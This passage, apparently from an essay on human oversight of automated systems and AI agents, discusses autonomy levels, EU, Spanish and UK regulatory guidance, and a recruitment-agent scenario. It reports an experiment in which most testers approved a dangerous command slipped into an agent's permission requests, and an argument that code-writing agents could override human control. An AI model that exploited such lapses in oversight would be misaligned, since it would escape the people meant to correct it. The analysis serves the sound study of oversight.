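EDPS guidance argues that after a failure, investigators should ask why the procedures and the volume of alerts made it hard for the operator to intervene, instead of asking why the operator didn't intervene. PPC Land quotes a warning in the Dutch draft guidance that an organisation must not shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. Neither document is binding, and a manager under pressure may still blame the reviewer.

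Records can also protect the person overseeing the system. A log might show that the screen hid the claimant's tenancy history, or that her manager had doubled the day's quota. But the log protects her only if she or her union can access it and the agency records managers' choices as carefully as hers.

Planted errors can help an agency tell whether an officer or the process is at fault. If nine out of ten officers miss the same false bank record, the agency should examine the screen, the training and the time limit. It has better grounds for looking at one officer's work if that officer repeatedly misses such errors and the other nine catch the false record with the same information and workload.

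## AI agents that act many times between human checks

An officer under design B has one proposed suspension to accept or reject. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so there may be no single decision for a person to review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. A typical agent works in a loop:

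1. A person sets a goal, such as filling a vacancy.
2. A language model writes a plan.
3. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or an email program.
4. The tool returns a result, and the model uses it to choose the next action or revise the plan.
5. The loop repeats until the model finishes, meets a problem it can't solve or stops to ask a question.

The benefits agency's fraud model turns the same kinds of records into a score every time, whereas an agent chooses its own steps, including which records to open. If it skips a slow website, the facts on that site will be missing from every later step, and a reviewer who sees only the result won't know that the agent skipped it.

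### Agents at home and at work

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are agents for everyday personal use. They can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI unveiled Dots on 29 September 2026 to compete with Muse. Each Dot is always on and has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Dots also work with the office messaging programs Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, 2026).

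Programmers have gone further than other workers in adopting agents. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Other employers have become more willing to use agents. In a PYMNTS survey of large American firms, the share of chief information officers who blocked meaningful autonomy for agents fell from 98.3 to 63.3 per cent between August and November 2025 (Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI*).

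### Five roles for the user

The older automation scales describe how a person and a machine share one decision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead classify agents by the user's role over a whole task. For a recruiter, the five levels might look like this:

- Operator: the recruiter plans the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a CV.
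- Collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the recruiter can take over at any point.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the recruiter's preferences. She can request changes but may be unable to take over.
- Approver: the agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs her consent to a consequential action.
- Observer: she can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

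Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, since the same model with the same tools could work at any level. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the available tools. An agent with no means of contacting applicants can't send a rejection, however rarely it consults the recruiter.

They also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would require a new certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

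The scale has two weaknesses as a measure of risk to rights. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent at the approver level might act without any human approval. The scale also measures the user's control and gives no role to the applicant, who has the most to lose.

### Does risk grow with the control given up?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that it does:

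1. Each higher level of autonomy gives the system choices that people used to make, such as which function to run, when to stop and, finally, what code to write.
2. Language models make mistakes, and over many steps one mistake leads to others.
3. An agent that can write and run code beyond predefined limits could override human control.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks.
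5. Developers should therefore build only agents that leave people some control.

Mitchell and colleagues reached the fourth step by examining values one at a time. They found that greater autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, but has mixed effects on efficiency and equity.

Feng and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't understand very complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. This objection to human control is a good reason to keep unqualified people from changing the result, but it doesn't justify removing the people who can stop the agent.

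Another objection is that autonomy and risk often diverge. Anthropic had its Claude model score almost a million agent actions on both, from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. But these are different tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues' argument is more plausible as a claim that less supervision makes the same task riskier.

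The third step should also be read narrowly. Programming agents now routinely write and run code, so the danger depends mostly on what that code can access.

The hardest objection is that the control people keep may be only token review, and losing that costs the applicants nothing.

### What people do when they supervise agents

Anthropic's data suggest that many users approve actions almost automatically. Claude Code used to ask permission for individual actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presented. They may have had more opinions about plans, but a plan also gives a person something substantial to judge.

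A high approval rate could mean that almost every request was harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

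An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. Even so, the fall in detection over a session fits earlier evidence on automation bias. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for many customers, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

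People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't show that users catch more harmful actions, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and also did so when the agent was slow or doing too much.

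On Anthropic's wider platform, 73 per cent of actions seemed to have some human involvement. This is an upper estimate because the classifier sometimes marked actions as having it when they did not. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones.

Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where a bad program may crash or fail a test. Mistakes are harder to notice when an agent turns away a good applicant, because no error message appears.

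### An agent that finds, ranks and rejects applicants

Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent writes the selection criteria, looks for candidates online, checks their backgrounds, ranks them and emails the unsuccessful ones. Each step can affect someone's rights, and the recruiter's ability to correct it changes as the agent proceeds.

| Step | What could go wrong | What the recruiter could still change |
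|---|---|---|
| Writing criteria | A demand for unbroken employment excludes many mothers | The criteria, before they exclude anyone |
| Searching for candidates | The agent collects unnecessary personal data or overlooks a group | The search terms, but she can't see whom the search missed |
| Checking backgrounds | The agent attaches another person's debts to an applicant | The false record, if she can see its source |
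| Ranking | A biased score puts a good applicant near the bottom | The order, if she reads beyond the top few |
| Arranging interviews | The agent loses a request for a sign language interpreter | The booking, until the interview takes place |
| Sending rejections | An applicant loses the job without a way to contest the result | The decision, until someone else has the job |

An agent screening job applicants might search the web for someone with a common name and find a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else. It then lowers the applicant's score, ranks her 640th and writes a polite rejection. A recruiter who sees only the email would find nothing to correct, because the mistake happened three steps earlier, in what looked like an ordinary web search.

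Small errors also accumulate. If each of five selection steps wrongly loses 3 per cent of the suitable people who remain, the share left at the end is:

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.859$$

The agent would lose about 141 of 1,000 suitable people. A recruiter who corrected every mistake at the last step would still lose 115, because she would never see the people lost at earlier steps.

### What regulators have said about agents

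The European Commission's draft guidelines also apply the rule against splitting up a high-risk system to an agent's linked actions. In recruitment, the Commission's page of examples, *Employment*, classes candidate sourcing, ranking and background checks as high-risk but exempts tools that only schedule interviews or acknowledge applications. An employer's agent that did all of these would be high-risk as a whole, unless the scheduling part was genuinely separable and did not influence the selection.

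The guidelines also affect general agents such as Dots and Muse. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. An employer that turned a general agent into a recruitment tool could take on the provider's duties.

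Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published detailed advice on AI agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains responsible for what the agent does with personal data. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD does not regard every agent's workflow as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. It still wants organisations to assess actions that affect people indirectly, such as lowering an applicant's score after a background check. It also wants them to take particular care with irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending messages.

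In January 2026, Britain's ICO published a report on agents that offers early thinking, not formal guidance (Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*). The ICO expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions, and warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly or let it process more personal data than it needs (SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*). For example, "Find us the best person" would be too broad a purpose because it sets no limit on where the agent may look.

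### Three ways to supervise the recruitment agent

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the agent takes 6,000 actions and rejects 900 of them.

If the recruiter has to approve every action and each approval takes ten seconds, she will spend almost 17 hours on requests such as permission to open a file. The experiment with the 1,053 testers suggests that she will soon stop noticing the dangerous requests. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making people safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its evidence supports it.

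If the recruiter had to approve only the agent's irreversible actions, she would still have many to check. Anthropic's study classed just 0.8 per cent of agents' actions as irreversible, but the share would be far higher in recruitment, because the employer can't unsend any of the 900 rejections. Spending five minutes on each applicant's file would take her 75 hours. If she looked only at the emails, she would finish quickly but miss the false bankruptcy. This method also does nothing for people the agent never found, because the agent took no irreversible action towards them.

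An audit afterwards can reveal patterns that no single file would show, such as a high rejection rate for women with career breaks. It depends on good logs, which may also help applicants. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*, the AEPD notes that prompts can be personal data, so people may have a right to see them. But if 90 of the 900 rejections were wrong, a random sample of 100 rejections would contain only about ten of them. The employer would not know who the other 80 or so were, and someone else might already have the job by the time of the audit.

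The employer could get more from the recruiter's time by having her approve the criteria before the search begins and holding all the rejections until she has audited a sample. If she found a fault, the agent could rank everyone again before anyone received an email. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the rejections outside the sample would still be solely automated, so those applicants would need a way to contest them. An automated check like Anthropic's would not replace the audit, because Anthropic built its check to block destructive or irreversible actions and data leaks, not unfair rankings.
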